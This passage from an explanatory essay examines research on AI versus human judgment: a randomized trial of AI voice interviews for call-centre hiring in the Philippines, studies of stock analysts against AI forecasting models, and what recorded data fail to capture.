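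The experiment took place at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. Of the 67,056 eligible applicants, a computer randomly assigned 13,557 to an interview with a recruiter and 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, and let the other 13,396 choose. The interview lasted 10 to 20 minutes and followed a guide with up to 14 topics, such as shift work, career goals and past jobs, and allowed follow-up questions. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores, rated the interview from 1 to 3, and decided whether to make an offer.

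Most recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than they did, and 61% had expected its interviews to be worse.

| Share of all applicants assigned | Recruiter interviewed | AI interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Started the job | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.6% | 5.4% |

All three differences are too large to be due to chance. The recruiters probably didn't make more offers to the AI's applicants simply by being more lenient. Per 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and ten more people starting work. Normally only about two thirds of those who get an offer start, so ten extra offers from a lower standard should have produced seven extra starts at most. Either the recruiters chose better, or the interview itself changed the applicants, for example by telling more of them what the job involved.

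Among people who started the job, about 82% were still there a month later, whether AI or a person had interviewed them. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants interviewed by AI who accepted an offer and started the job were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days, but in the 2025 draft that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

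Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to better information. In the transcripts, half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. This was partly because recruiters more often ended a call early, for instance when an applicant lived too far away, which saves time and loses little information. About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% broke down for technical reasons.

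The newest version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, adds that the productivity of the people hired did not fall, and puts more emphasis on consistency. When dozens of recruiters each run interviews slightly differently, some of the variation in what they learn has nothing to do with the applicants. An interviewer that asks everybody in much the same way removes this variation.

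The experiment bears on redundancy because recruiters who interviewed applicants themselves, especially in person at a recruitment site, knew things that were not in the recording. When the AI did the interview, they had only the recording, the transcript and the test. Losing their own impressions did not lead to worse hires, so in these jobs those impressions were probably worth little, or the AI's fuller interview made up for them. Recruiters seem to have given less weight to the interview rating and more to the English test for applicants they had not interviewed.

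The trial cannot show whether recruiters were needed for the decision, because it did not compare their decisions with a formula's. The firm could fit an equation that predicts how long hires stay from their interview ratings and test scores, but it does not know how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. It could learn this for borderline applicants by making offers to some of them at random.

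Evidence should also come from other sources. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid post as chief AI economist at the partner firm, though the firm had no role in the analysis. He thinks the approach suits high-volume, structured jobs best. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) calls the outcome evidence unusually direct, but warns that a fluent interview can reward a way of speaking that has nothing to do with the work. That matters less in a call centre than in an accounts department.

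In *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of an AI interview passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from résumés. Résumés contain rather little information about applicants for early-career technical jobs, so the result supports collecting more information, whether a person or an AI collects it.

### Stock analysts and satellite pictures

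Stock analysts predict share prices and company earnings for investors. Decades of their forecasts are on record, along with the actual results, so researchers can measure what the analysts add to public data.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, trained an "AI analyst" to predict share prices 12 months ahead from company accounts, industry and economic figures, and the text of company disclosures. They deliberately left out the analysts' forecasts. For 2001 to 2018, the AI's prediction was closer than the analyst's in 55.9% of cases in the 2022 draft and 54.5% in the published article, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). Analysts did better on firms in financial distress and firms with many intangible assets, such as research or a strong team. The AI did better when there was a lot of public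 information.

Cao and colleagues then gave the AI the analysts' forecasts as inputs. In the 2022 draft, the combined model was more accurate than the AI alone in 55.8% of cases, a modest gain. It helped more with the worst mistakes, defined as errors larger than 90% of all analysts' errors on the same firm over the previous three years. In the published version, the combined model avoids about 90% of the analysts' mistakes of this size and 40% of the AI's.

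The draft also reports that analysts working alone fell further behind the AI as the volume of public information grew, but the amount their forecasts added to the combined model did not shrink. Analysts had trouble reading all the extra information, but what they knew from other sources remained useful.

van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, took the same approach to company earnings, from one quarter to two years ahead. They fed analysts' forecasts into a random forest together with balance-sheet and economic data. The forecasts were too high on average, and more so for the more distant future. Even so, they were among the most important predictors, and the other public data did not make them redundant. The forest could correct the optimism and keep the rest.

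In van Binsbergen and colleagues' data, simple linear formulas without analysts' forecasts predicted less accurately than the analysts did, unlike the formulas in Meehl's comparisons. They explain this with a small model in which earnings depend linearly on some facts and nonlinearly on others. Analysts understand some of the nonlinear effects and know something that the data omit, but they overlook other useful facts. A linear formula misses all the nonlinear effects. A random forest that has both the data and the forecasts can capture most of these influences on earnings.

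Both studies show that analysts add information to a large body of public data, but the effect of richer data is less clear. In the 2010s, investors began to buy counts of cars in retailers' parking lots, made from satellite images. These counts could replace some of what analysts learned by visiting shops to see how busy they were. Cao and colleagues compared analysts with the AI before and after such data became available for particular firms. Analysts improved relative to the AI, mainly when their employers were hiring people with AI skills.

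This does not prove that people keep up with new data, though it is sometimes read that way, because the AI's inputs, as described in the draft, did not include the satellite counts. The counts gave the analysts more private information. The redundancy test would give the counts to the AI as well and check whether the analysts' forecasts still improved its predictions for the retailers covered. The study did not run this test, although it had most of what it needed.

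New data can also change what people look for. In a 2024 article, Olivier Dessaint, Thierry Foucault and Laurent Frésard argue that most alternative data concern the near future, so analysts who have them spend less effort on the distant future. They found that analysts more exposed to social media data made more informative short-term forecasts and less informative long-term ones. The analysts' long-term forecasts would then be less useful than before to an AI with the same data, even though the data contain nothing about the long term.

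### What a recording misses

People may say less when they know that a machine is listening. A patient who drinks heavily might ask his doctor to stop the recording before he mentions it, or not mention it at all. If patients often do this, the transcripts will understate drinking, and a model that uses them will underestimate the risk for the patients who hide it. If the doctor ticks a box for suspected heavy drinking and the transcript doesn't mention alcohol, that disagreement is useful to the model, as it was with the wristband and the pain entry.

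In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was a program were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves than those who believed a person was controlling it. In the Philippine experiment, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter, though only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it. Applicants who expect a fair hearing may also say more.

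Sensors also miss what happens out of their range. For example, a daughter phones the ward to say that her father stopped taking his tablets a week ago, or an analyst learns from a former colleague that a firm's best engineers are leaving. A camera over the bed would not record the first fact, and a satellite would not record the second, at least until the consequences appeared.

The AI interviewer already asks follow-up questions, and a hospital system could phone the daughter, but first a person has to suspect, or a program has to flag, that there is something to ask about. The recruiting firm's guide covers topics that its staff learned to care about from earlier applicants, so it works best for facts that come up often. Ending every interview with an open question such as "Has anything changed lately?" would catch some of the rest.

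There is little evidence so far on whether flexible questions improve predictions. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reviews earlier studies of AI interviews. Two of them compared AI interviews with fixed questions, but they measured the quality of the answers, such as how long they were and how much they covered. A third used people's marketing ratings and rankings as its target, which comes closer to prediction, but its fixed questionnaire had no follow-up questions. Any difference between the interview and the questionnaire could therefore come from asking more questions, not from choosing them to suit the person.

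A model can prompt staff, as well as patients, for information. The ward system could prompt the nurse for a rating only when the wristband reading conflicts with her last pain entry, which would take her less time than rating every patient on every shift.
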